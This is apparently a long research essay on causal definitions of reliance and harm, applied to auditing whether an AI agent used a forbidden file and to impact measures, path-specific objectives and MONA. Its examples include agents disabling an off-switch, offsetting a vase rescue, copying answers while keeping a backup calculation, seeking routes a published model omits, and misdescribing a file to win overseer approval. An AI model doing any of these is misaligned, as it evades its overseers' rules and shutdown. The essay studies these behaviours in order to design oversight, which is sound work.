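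A trusted base suits rules about reliability better than rules about copying. Suppose an agent copies an answer from a forbidden file, checks it with a trusted program, and calculates the answer itself if the check fails. If its calculation is also in the trusted base, the correctness of its answer doesn't depend on the file. That might satisfy an engineer who only needs a correct answer, but an examiner would still object that the agent copied.

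Since the permitted changes are not part of the code, Koppel and Jackson conclude that program text alone generally can't settle questions of dependence. They think any definition that let it do so would be flawed. Whether a program depends on something is determined by what would happen under possible changes, and the programmer's intentions affect which changes are possible. A software engineer may assume that one module's failure can't affect another, but a security engineer who can't rule out an attack won't. By the same argument, we could not determine from an agent's complete code and logs whether it relied on a file.

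### One server, four verdicts

The choice of outcome can affect the verdict more than the choice of definition. In Lee and Bareinboim's file-server example, the three policies for handling Alice's and Bob's uploads give three different verdicts when the outcome records whose file the server kept, but the same verdict when it records only that a file arrived. Lee and Bareinboim check the updated Halpern–Pearl definition, the Beckers–Vennekens definition, CNESS and their own, and all four agree in every case. The but-for test also gives the right answer for the more detailed outcome. It fails only for the coarser one, where each upload is a cause under the other four definitions but neither is a but-for cause.

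In the enzyme dispute, "Claude reported a new enzyme system" is a broad outcome that the agents might have reached in many ways. "Claude reported these genes in these viruses" is more specific, and would be more likely to depend on the Copenhagen team's notes if the agents had used them. Anthropic would presumably prefer the broad description and Mestre the specific one.

A modeler can also define the outcome so finely that anything that delays it by a moment counts as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim reply that a question about causes usually implies a contrast. Someone who asks "Why did the bottle shatter?" wants to know why it shattered instead of staying whole, so the outcome needs only those two values in the model. A ban on copying also implies a contrast, between an answer taken from the file and one obtained in a permitted way.

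Adding variables to a model can also change the verdict. Lee and Bareinboim cite a theorem by Halpern showing that, under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the verdict can alternate forever between "cause" and "not a cause" across a series of ever larger models, even though each model preserves all the relationships in the one before. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, the verdict in Halpern's series settles on "not a cause". That is more stable, but it favours anyone who wants to clear the agent, because one well-chosen addition can do so permanently.

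### The sceptics

Some philosophers think these problems show that the whole method is wrong. Glymour, Danks and colleagues (2010) argue in *Actual causation* that theorists generalise from intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases. An outcome that depends on three yes-or-no variables has 256 possible equations, and one that depends on five has more than four billion. They add that cases with more causes produce new puzzles, so a definition that handles Suzy and Billy may fail on larger examples.

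Glymour and colleagues also object that most accounts ignore how a system changes from its initial state. This matters for a forbidden file because a model that records only "the file is open" doesn't distinguish an agent that opened the file during a task from one that started with it already on its screen and may have done nothing. They also see no reason to treat philosophers' judgments about such cases as authoritative, and say there is little psychological research on whether the definitions match other people's judgments. They don't deny that a correct account is possible, but they doubt that the standard methods will lead to one.

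Glymour and colleagues subtitled their paper "a stone soup essay", after a story they retell in it. A hungry traveller boils a stone in water and announces a tasty soup, and the villagers add cabbage, salt and carrots until there is a meal for everyone. Presumably the stone stands for the definition and the added ingredients stand for the theorists' own judgments.

Rosenberg and Glymour make a more specific complaint in their review of Halpern's book. Under the modified definition, the obedient henchman's firing is not a cause of the death, and they show that adding probabilities doesn't change this. Suppose he obeys with probability p. His firing is not a cause if he obeys, and neither is his not firing if he disobeys. The probability that his action was a cause of the death is therefore zero, whatever p is.

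Koppel and Jackson, who build on Halpern's work, concede much of this. They say there is no standard for judging whether a definition of actual causation is correct, only arguments that it is useful and matches intuition. They also give two cases with the same causal graph. In one, rain wets the grass and stops a sprinkler from coming on, and we call the rain a cause of the wet grass. In the other, someone turns on a sprinkler five minutes before its timer would have. Many people would not say this caused the grass to be wet an hour later.

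An employer can decide what counts as using a file, much as a government can decide what counts as speeding. In this respect, the employer has an easier task than a philosopher, who can't simply decide whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter. The employer's intuitions are evidence of what the rule means, even if they are poor evidence about causation. But other people have to follow the rule, so they must be able to predict how the employer would judge a new case.

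### Defending models, or ranking them

Halpern's main reply is that we should expect verdicts to depend on models. He says that people who disagree about a cause should ask which model better represents the relevant features of the world. The crude model of Suzy and Billy, for example, leaves out whose rock hit the bottle. Lee and Bareinboim report that the philosopher Ned Hall thought it "plainly silly" to make causation relative to a model. They side with Halpern because a model makes the modeller's choices explicit, so others can examine them. This works well when both parties want the truth. But when one party built the agent and the other accuses it of copying, they may disagree about which features are relevant for the same reason that they disagree about the verdict.

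Halpern and Hitchcock proposed ranking situations by how normal they are, where "normal" can mean typical, expected or in line with a norm. The simplest version ignores witnesses less normal than what actually happened. Under this version, oxygen is not a cause of a forest fire, because a forest without oxygen would be very abnormal.

Rosenberg and Glymour trace several versions of this idea through Halpern's book and test them on Suzy and Billy:

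- If a witness must be at least as normal as reality, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause. The witness requires an accurate Billy to throw and miss, which is abnormal. This version also implies that a gardener who waters her plants as usual does not cause them to survive.
- If potential causes compete and the one with the most normal witness wins, the gardener's watering is a cause, but Suzy's throw still isn't one by itself. The most normal way to save the bottle is for neither child to throw.
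- If we compare the probabilities of whole sets of situations, Suzy's throw is a cause only if Billy probably wouldn't have thrown or is a bad shot.
- If we prefer witnesses that need fewer interventions, holding a variable at its actual value counts as an intervention. A witness then gets worse the more we deliberately keep it like reality.

Halpern suggests at one point that a miss by Billy need not be so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour compare this to arguing, "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p". They conclude that the plain modified definition handles Suzy and Billy better than any version that adds normality.

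Much of what normality contributes is unnecessary for a prohibition. We need it to choose between the match and the oxygen because nobody has said which one we are asking about, but a rule against using a file already specifies the possible cause. Normality may also do harm, since the simplest version of the ranking can lead us to clear an agent that copied but had a backup. Lee and Bareinboim prefer to keep normality as a separate layer on top of the definition, so that we can see which verdicts come from the equations and which from the ranking. An auditor who uses normality should probably do the same.

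In *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tried to remove part of the dependence on models. Under this theory, removing an inessential variable from a model never changes whether one event caused another. Gallow suggests thinking of a cause as something that passes on deviant behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the default. The theory would stop an auditor from changing a verdict by adding inessential variables. But someone would still have to decide which behaviour is the default. The variables that matter most in a dispute about copying, such as which source the answer came from, may also well be essential, so leaving them out could still change the verdict.

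### Alternatives the agent really had

*A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) limits the permitted changes according to what the agent could have done. In its starting example, a person aborts a process only if an alarm sounds and there is enough time to respond (H = A and T), and something bad happens if the person doesn't abort (B = not H). The alarm sounds, but too late for the person to respond. Setting H to 1 removes the bad outcome, which makes it look as if the person could have prevented it. But the person could not have aborted in time, so we should ask why there was so little time.

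One proposal leaves the causal model as it is and adds a list of actions for each agent. Each action sets one variable that the agent controls, uses up some resource such as time or money, and is available only if a condition holds, which can cover permissions and what the agent can observe. An agent could have prevented an outcome only if some sequence of available actions, within the agent's resources, would have prevented it. If every action is always available and uses no resources, this reduces to ordinary interventions on the variables that the agent controls.

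In their main example, a group can pause a system under attack if enough members approve. Suppose three of the five members had to approve and none did, so the attack caused a loss. An ordinary intervention could set "the system pauses" to 1, but nobody controls that variable directly. No single member could have prevented the loss, but any three together could have if there was still time to approve.

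Deciding whether a suitable sequence of actions exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete, so probably no fast method works in every case. Checking a proposed sequence is easy, however, so an auditor could ask whoever claims that an alternative existed to produce the sequence.

*Feasible Counterfactual Reasoning for Responsibility and Recourse*, an earlier draft of the proposal, distinguishes its approach from normality, which ranks alternatives by how typical they are, and from constraints that rule out impossible states for everyone. One can combine the approaches, for instance by ranking only the alternatives that the agent could have carried out.

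This approach would improve one part of the debate about backups by requiring that an agent claiming it would have calculated the answer without the file had the time, computing power and permission to do so. If the calculation needed five hours and the agent had two, it had no backup. The approach would also protect an agent that could not avoid seeing the file's answer because it appeared in a message the agent had to read.

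But Chakraborty and colleagues study what an agent could have prevented, and reliance is not always about that. The most useful test for copying was often whether the agent would have failed if the file's content had been wrong. The agent usually can't change that content, so a test restricted to the agent's own alternatives would exclude the question. An auditor should apply the restriction to claims about what the agent could have done, but can still consider changes to the file.

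### Writing the model into the rule

A prohibition, unlike a broken bottle, has an author who can state their intentions before anything happens. Koppel and Jackson say that intentions determine which changes are relevant. The employer could publish a model with the rule, listing the variables and their possible values, the outcome, the permitted changes and the definition of causation. For a ban on copying, the outcome might be which source the delivered answer came from, and the permitted changes might be blanking the file or putting a wrong answer in it. The employer could also include the seven answer-file cases, or others like them, with the intended verdict for each.

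This answers much of the sceptical case. Nobody could choose variables after seeing which verdict they would produce, and the worked cases would show the agent what to expect. If the definition gave the wrong verdict on one of them, the employer could change it before anyone relied on it. But Glymour and colleagues' point about the number of possible cases still applies. Agreement on seven small cases leaves much uncertain about an eighth.

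The employer can decide in advance that the model will include a variable for whether the agent calculates, but can't decide what this agent would have done without the file. The employer has to find that out by experiment or infer it from records, so two auditors could use the same published variables and still write different equations.

The employer may also fail to foresee a variable that matters, such as a log that contains a copy of the file. Every verdict based on the model then leaves out that route to the file's contents. An agent can also use a published model to find routes it omits. If the only variable for access is "opens the file", an agent that wants the answer has a reason to search for cached previews or ask a colleague who has read the file.

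The rule could let auditors add variables later, but Halpern's theorem suggests that a determined party could keep finding additions that reverse the verdict. As a precaution, the rule could allow an addition only if records show that the route or source it represents existed, and could require auditors to report the verdict both with and without it. If the verdicts differ, the employer could treat the current case as undecided and use the larger model in later cases.

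## Writing the prohibition into an agent's objective

Auditors can use a published causal model to judge an agent after it has acted. Designers can also try to prevent violations by changing the agent's objective. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward, so a designer can subtract reward for forbidden effects, or withhold it when the agent succeeds by a forbidden route. Both methods require a formula to compute the causal judgment at every step, with no auditor to correct it.

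Much of the early work concerned side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase by taking the shortest path. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so they subtract a general penalty for changing the world, known as an impact measure. The agent's total reward at each step is

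r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the next state. The baseline s′_{t+1} is the state we compare it with, d measures the difference, and β sets how much the difference matters. A suitable β stops the agent from breaking a vase to save a few seconds but still lets it break eggs to make an omelette.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the penalty amounts to a but-for test. The agent loses reward for differences that would not exist without its action, but not for outcomes that would have come about anyway. The research on impact measures discussed here does not use definitions of actual causation, so asking whether those definitions would fix the measures' failures goes beyond that research.

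An impact measure would do little to enforce a ban on reading a file, because reading leaves the file intact and changes almost nothing else. It is better suited to rules about what an agent does to the world than to rules about where it gets its information. But it shares several failures with the but-for test, and an agent with the measure in its objective has a reason to exploit them.

### Baselines and measures

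Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The starting state is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but had done nothing instead of its latest one.

They also need a measure of difference. In a world without chance, let R(x; y) be γ_r raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, or 0 if it can't get there. The discount γ_r is at most 1. Relative reachability is the average loss of access to all possible states S:

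d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, giving four states, and let γ_r = 1. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, which gives a deviation of 1/2 from the starting state. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for a deviation of 3/4. An older measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gives the maximum of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the other.

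Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced access to states with the ability to pursue goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward of kind i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

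R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) can be the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. λ sets the weight of the penalty. The idea is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the one its designers meant to give it. Turner and colleagues tested the method on gridworlds, small grids of squares that an agent moves around. Five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

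### Undoing a rescue

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent learns a behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. It takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back so that it breaks.

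We can see why in a simplified version with three states: the vase is on the belt, off the belt or broken. It starts on the belt and will break at the next step unless the agent removes it. Let γ_r = 0.99 and β = 100, which are among the values they tried.

Suppose the agent removes the vase at step 1. In the inaction baseline, the vase is already broken. The agent could still break it by putting it back and waiting, but this would take two steps, so R for the broken-vase state is 0.99² = 0.9801 instead of 1. The other two states are easier to reach than in the baseline, so they add nothing. The deviation is (1 − 0.9801)/3 ≈ 0.0066, and the agent loses 0.66 points per step.

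If the agent keeps the vase off the belt, it incurs this penalty for all 20 steps and loses 13.3 points in total. If it puts the vase back at step 2, it loses 0.66 points, then 0.33 while the vase is on the belt, and nothing after the vase breaks. The table gives the total reward for each choice.

| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | −1,327 | 0 | 0 |
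| Removes it and keeps it off | 36.7 | 36.7 | 49.3 |
| Removes it and puts it back | −1,145 | 49.0 | −16.3 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent does best by putting the vase back on the belt for any positive β, however small. With γ_r = 1, keeping the vase off the belt would incur no penalty to offset, because the agent could still break it later.

Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent for the rescue only once. The agent then loses 65.7 points if it puts the vase back. The vase is still intact just after the agent puts it back, so the penalty has to cover delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues account for these by comparing what would happen if the agent did nothing after its latest action with what would happen if it had also skipped that action. The figures in the table use a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

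### Paying for changes that others make

The starting-state column has a different problem, which is that the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause. An agent that does nothing loses 1,327 points because the belt broke the vase. In another gridworld, a belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility as the measure, the agent takes the sushi off the belt on the way to its goal, because it would lose reward if the person ate it. An agent is called clingy if it tries to avoid a penalty by stopping other people from changing things.

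This is a failure of causal attribution, which the but-for test fixes. The person would have eaten the sushi even without the agent, so the agent has no reason to interfere under either inaction baseline.

Clinginess is harder to avoid when people respond to what the agent does. Suppose an agent publishes a bus timetable, and a resident who reads it sells a car they would otherwise have kept. The timetable is a but-for cause of the sale, and it remains a cause under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Treating the resident's decision as a free choice that breaks the causal chain would let an agent avoid penalties by persuading or threatening people into doing things for it. Designers have to decide which ways of influencing people are acceptable, because they can't derive this from a definition of causation.

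### Backups in the baseline

Some of the other failures are cases of preemption. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent ever did nothing. The agent loses no reward for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. An actual-cause test would fix this. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, we can hold "the car crashes" at its actual value of 0 and suppose that the agent did nothing. The coffee then stays in its cup, so the agent's action caused the spill.

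They suggest using a better baseline instead, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one that works for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a proposal to compare an agent with one that always delegates to a human, though this was meant for judging performance, not side effects. On the winding road, the baseline would be letting a human drive.

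Turner and colleagues found a similar problem with an off-switch. Someone will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is one point for each step the agent stays on. With a discount of γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at step 1 makes 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points attainable. Doing nothing at step 1 leaves 249 points attainable, because the agent could still disable the switch at step 2. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250. The agent avoids most of the penalty because it could have disabled the switch a moment later, just as an agent that copies an answer passes the but-for test because it could have calculated the answer.

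The proposed solution is to assume that the agent keeps doing nothing at later steps. In the language of actual causation, this holds the backup, "the agent disables the switch later", at its actual value of 0, just as a backup is held fixed to show that Suzy's throw is a cause.

An actual-cause test would fix only half of the offsetting problem. The agent that puts the vase back would lose reward for breaking it, even though the belt would have broken it anyway. But the agent that keeps the vase off the belt caused the vase to survive, so it would still be penalized at every step. Stepwise inaction works better because it penalizes each action only once. To remove the penalty for a rescue altogether, designers would have to specify which changes are good.

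Impact measures have not moved far beyond simple environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) explains that they require observable states, which agents in open-ended environments don't have. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied unwanted changes by language-model agents at evaluation time, for example by simulating tools so that risky actions do no damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers.

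### Two causal definitions of harm

An impact measure can penalise an agent for rescuing a vase because it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A rule such as "do no harm" needs a definition of harm that does, and two papers from 2022 offer causal definitions.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action ā. If the agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

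h = Σ_{y*} P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where U is the affected person's utility. This is the expected loss compared with the default, counting only the cases in which the person would have been better off.

In the main example Richens and colleagues use, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. But the second treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it, 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the total. If survival is worth 1, its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0. To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace its utility U with U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the weight given to it. With λ = 1, the first treatment is worth 0.8 and the second 0.7.

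Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d instead of a default action, together with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. An event X = x harms someone if:

- The outcome o is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- X = x rather than some alternative x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something worse than o. The default distinguishes harming people from failing to benefit them. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect a tip, but perhaps not in Europe.

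One of their examples is a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. If we hold "hits the other car" at its actual value of 0 and suppose the car had not steered away, Bob is unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him. The harm was not strict, because without the steering he would have been hurt more badly. With doing nothing as the default, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of max{0, 0 − 0.5} = 0. Bob replies that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If that is true and alerting him was an option, the harm was strict. With alerting him as the default, the formula gives a harm of 0.5.

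The two definitions also handle preemption differently. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. The equations are the same as for an agent that reads a forbidden file and so skips its calculation. Under Richens and colleagues' basic formula, Alice did no harm, because Bob would have lost his clubs anyway. They therefore add a path-specific version, in which changing Alice's action has effects only along chosen paths. If we block the path through Eve, she still steals nothing, so Bob would have kept his clubs and Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues reach the same conclusion without choosing a path, because their definition of causation lets us hold Eve's behaviour fixed. They object that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result.

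Richens and colleagues reply that the definition finds harm where there is none because it allows any fact to be held fixed. In their example, an officer sees a soldier drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer does nothing, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and suppose that the officer attempted a rescue, the soldier survives. The other definition therefore implies that the officer's inaction harmed the soldier, although he would have died either way. The condition for strict harm doesn't prevent this result, since it excludes only alternatives that would have been worse.

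They also give two stories with the same equations. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. They conclude from these stories that someone has to specify which paths matter, since most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. This is easier for a prohibition than for a general theory of harm, because whoever forbids a particular path already knows which one to test. When nobody can list the paths in advance, the definition based on actual causation is more useful, though it leads to some false accusations.

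Counterfactual harm can also produce inconsistent rankings. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for treating tuberculosis, with outcomes scored from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
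| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with none, at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. An agent that always switched to the option less likely to cause harm could therefore switch through all three and end up where it started. Richens and colleagues' adjusted utility avoids this as long as the default stays the same, because each option then has a single value.

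*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures, at each step, the proportion of people who would do worse under one action than under another, even if the first is better on average. This proportion is hard to check because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that observational data can't establish counterfactual harm without further assumptions.

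### Blocking one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, come closest to writing "do not use this channel" as a goal. They were concerned with parts of the world that an agent should not use as a means, such as people's political beliefs. It is hard to say which beliefs an agent should promote, so they try to remove its reason to change beliefs at all. They call such a part of the world delicate. To calculate the objective:

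1. Draw a causal graph and mark the delicate variables, Z.
2. Choose a default action ā and work out how Z would develop after it. Call the result Z_ā.
3. For each possible action a, calculate its effects on everything else, keeping Z at Z_ā.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in this altered model.

The agent maximises the expected value of U_{π, Z_ā, a}, where π is the policy we assume for its later actions. Richens and colleagues' path-specific harm also sets the values of the blocked variables, but it keeps them at the values they actually had, while a path-specific objective gives them the values they would have had under the default.

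The default for Z matters here too. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to set it by simulating what Z would do under a trusted policy. If that is impossible, designers can use a rule for how Z usually changes or keep Z at its current value.

Their first test is a gridworld in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. If the objective keeps the person's position fixed at "on the path", pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

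We can apply this to a forbidden file by supposing that a colleague has read it and would tell the agent the answer if asked. As before, a correct answer is worth 10 and calculating subtracts 4. Ordinarily, asking is worth 10 and calculating is worth 6, so the agent asks. Let Z be the colleague's reply and let the default be not asking, so that Z_ā is "no reply". Asking is then worth 0, because the agent would have no answer to deliver, so it calculates instead. This result is the same whether or not the agent could have found the answer without the colleague.

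But if the colleague sends the answer without being asked, the agent will use it, just as the other agent took the short way once the person was in the river. The objective removes the incentive, as Everitt and colleagues define it, to obtain the answer, but an answer that arrives anyway still influences the agent. This fits the purpose view much better than the information-flow view. To prevent any use of the answer, designers would also have to make the agent choose as if it had not seen the reply.

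The agent can also still affect Z. A path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalizes changing people's beliefs, so the agent may change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require Z to be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, but they say stability seems hard to prove.

Their second test shows what can go wrong without it. In a simulation of a content recommender, users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without meaningfully reducing the recommender's accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

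Experiments alone can't determine these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also need a correct causal graph. If the agent can get the colleague's answer through a shared log that the graph omits, the objective still rewards it for doing so.

In medicine, researchers use the same idea to choose treatments. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes in the presence of causal mediation* (2026) describes a rule for HIV drugs that maximises their effect on patients' immune cell counts while fixing how regularly patients take them at the level expected under a reference treatment. Leaving out the cost of treatment, it chooses the a that maximises

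E[Y(a, M₋₁(a), M₁(a₀)) | X]

where Y is the health outcome, X describes the patient, M₁ is the blocked intermediate variable, M₋₁ is all the others, and a₀ is the reference treatment.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes an AI training method with a related effect. The method trains each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, leaving out rewards from later steps. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas an agent trained this way has an incentive to control only the next state and the reward and approval its action receives. One can read this as blocking every path through later states.

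Suppose an agent copies a forbidden file into its notes at step 1 and uses the notes to answer correctly at step 5. Ordinary training would reinforce the copying because it led to success. Under MONA, the success at step 5 would not reinforce the copying, so the agent would be rewarded for it only if the overseer approved of it at step 1. The agent would still have an incentive to influence that approval, for instance by describing the file as ordinary background material.

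## Finding causes in logs and program traces

Training an agent on a causal objective requires judging at every step whether the agent relied on X. An auditor who works afterwards has more time and a record of what happened. If the record comes with a causal model or can be replayed, the auditor can try to compute whether the agent relied on a given file. Some of these computations take seconds and others are infeasible, and it is usually harder to show that the agent did not rely on the file than to show that it did.

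### The cost of checking one cause

Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it once we hold some set of variables at their actual values. We can check a proposed set quickly by fixing its variables, changing the event and solving the equations once. Finding the set is harder, because 1,000 variables have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions we can check quickly, and no known method solves every case quickly.

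The proof takes a formula φ with n yes-or-no variables and turns the question of whether any combination of values makes φ true into a question about a single cause. The model has a switch X₀, variables X₁ to Xₙ that each copy the switch, and an outcome Y that is 1 exactly when X₀ is 1 and φ is true. The switch is off, so every variable is 0. Turning it on also turns on every copy except those we hold at their actual value of 0. We can produce any combination of values by choosing which copies to hold, so X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some combination makes φ true. A fast method for answering every question about single causes would therefore also quickly determine whether a given formula can be made true.

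The older definitions are even harder to check. Their restoration test must hold for every subset of certain variables, so checking a proposed witness can itself take a long search. Under the original definition, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP, although *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* notes that it is only NP-complete when every variable has two values. The updated definition allows joint causes, so we also have to show that no smaller subset of the proposed cause is itself a cause, and the problem is complete for the class D₂ᴾ. Under the modified definition, joint causes require an NP search for a witness and a separate proof of minimality, which puts the problem in the lower class D₁ᴾ.

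An auditor can therefore show that reading the file was a cause by publishing a witness that anyone can check, but a finding of non-reliance requires ruling out every possible witness, and there may be no short proof of that. The task is harder under a rule that also counts parts of causes, because the auditor must consider every group of events that the reading could belong to.

### Solvers and sampling

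NP-completeness describes the worst case, and engineers often solve large NP-complete problems with SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, translate the modified definition into such a formula for models with yes-or-no variables. To test whether reading a file caused an agent's success, the formula would require that:

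- the background variables have their actual values;
- the agent fails (Y = 0);
- the agent doesn't read the file (R = 0);
- every other variable either obeys its equation or keeps its actual value.

For the agent that finished its calculation but delivered the file's answer (FR = R; FW = W and not R; Y = FR or FW), the formula has one solution, W = 1, FR = 0 and FW = 0. With R = 0, the equation for FW would give 1, but the formula also allows FW to keep its actual value of 0. Reading the file is therefore a cause, and the solution contains the witness. With two agreeing sources (Y = R or W), the formula has no solution because W must stay at 1, which keeps Y at 1, so reading is not a cause by itself.

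Checking minimality with this method may require listing every solution of a second formula, which can exhaust a computer's memory. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) avoids this by using an optimiser to remove the outcome while changing as few of the suspected events as possible. It also presents a version that doesn't need suspected events as input and looks for the cause with the highest degree of responsibility.

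Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm for productive causation follows each path from the candidate cause to the outcome, checks that every intermediate event is itself a cause, and considers as witnesses only variables that feed into the path. They prove that its running time is at most about n² · d^(c·k^L), where n is the number of variables, d is the number of values each can take, k is the largest number of direct causes of any variable, L is the length of the longest path, and c is a constant. For fixed k and L, this bound is polynomial in n and d.

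*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, from September 2026, replaces the search for a witness with sampling. In the version compared with exact methods, each sample changes a few random suspects, holds randomly selected witnesses at their actual values and reruns the model. A suspect's score is the share of its samples in which the outcome changed. The test model contains many copies of the Suzy and Billy story, and the outcome requires every bottle to shatter.

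| Method | Size of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every witness (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Above 30 variables | Usually no answer in 5 minutes |
| SAT solver (Ibrahim and colleagues) | About 4,100 variables | Under 4 seconds for the fastest version, up to 19 for the one that finds the smallest witness |
| Optimisers (Ibrahim and Pretschner) | Up to 8,207 variables | All 224 large queries, each within about 100 seconds; the SAT method answered 187 |
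| Finding a cause without suspects (Ibrahim and Pretschner) | Up to 8,207 variables | 63 of 67 large queries |
| Productive causation (Lee and Bareinboim) | 20 variables, at most 3 direct causes each | Median under 1 second |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl, Beckers–Vennekens and CNESS, in the same test | Beyond about 12 variables | Over the 10-second limit |
| Exact search, in the September 2026 test | 17 variables | Over the 60-minute limit |
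| Sampling, in the same test | Roughly 73 to 145 variables | Largest sizes reached in 60 minutes |

Lee and Bareinboim's program for the modified definition runs out of time at 12 variables in one test, while Ibrahim and Pretschner's program for the same definition handles 8,207 in another. Much of the difference arises because the programs use different methods and solve different problems. The first tries every subset of variables to find out whether an event belongs to *any* joint cause, while the second starts with a list of suspected causes and uses an industrial solver. Ibrahim and Pretschner's results therefore don't show that an auditor could apply the "part of a cause" test to thousands of events.

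An optimiser's answer can also wrongly suggest that an agent did not rely on a source. Suppose the agent has two agreeing sources and succeeds only if it also submits its answer on time (T = 1), so that Y = (R or W) and T. If the auditor enters all three events as suspects, the optimiser reports only T, because changing T is the smallest change that makes the agent fail. But reading and calculating together are also a minimal cause, so the report omits a cause that includes the reading. Similarly, the version that needs no suspects explains the broken bottle by "Suzy's rock hits", not by her throw. For the agent that copied with a calculation in reserve, this version would report the delivery of the file's answer but not the reading.

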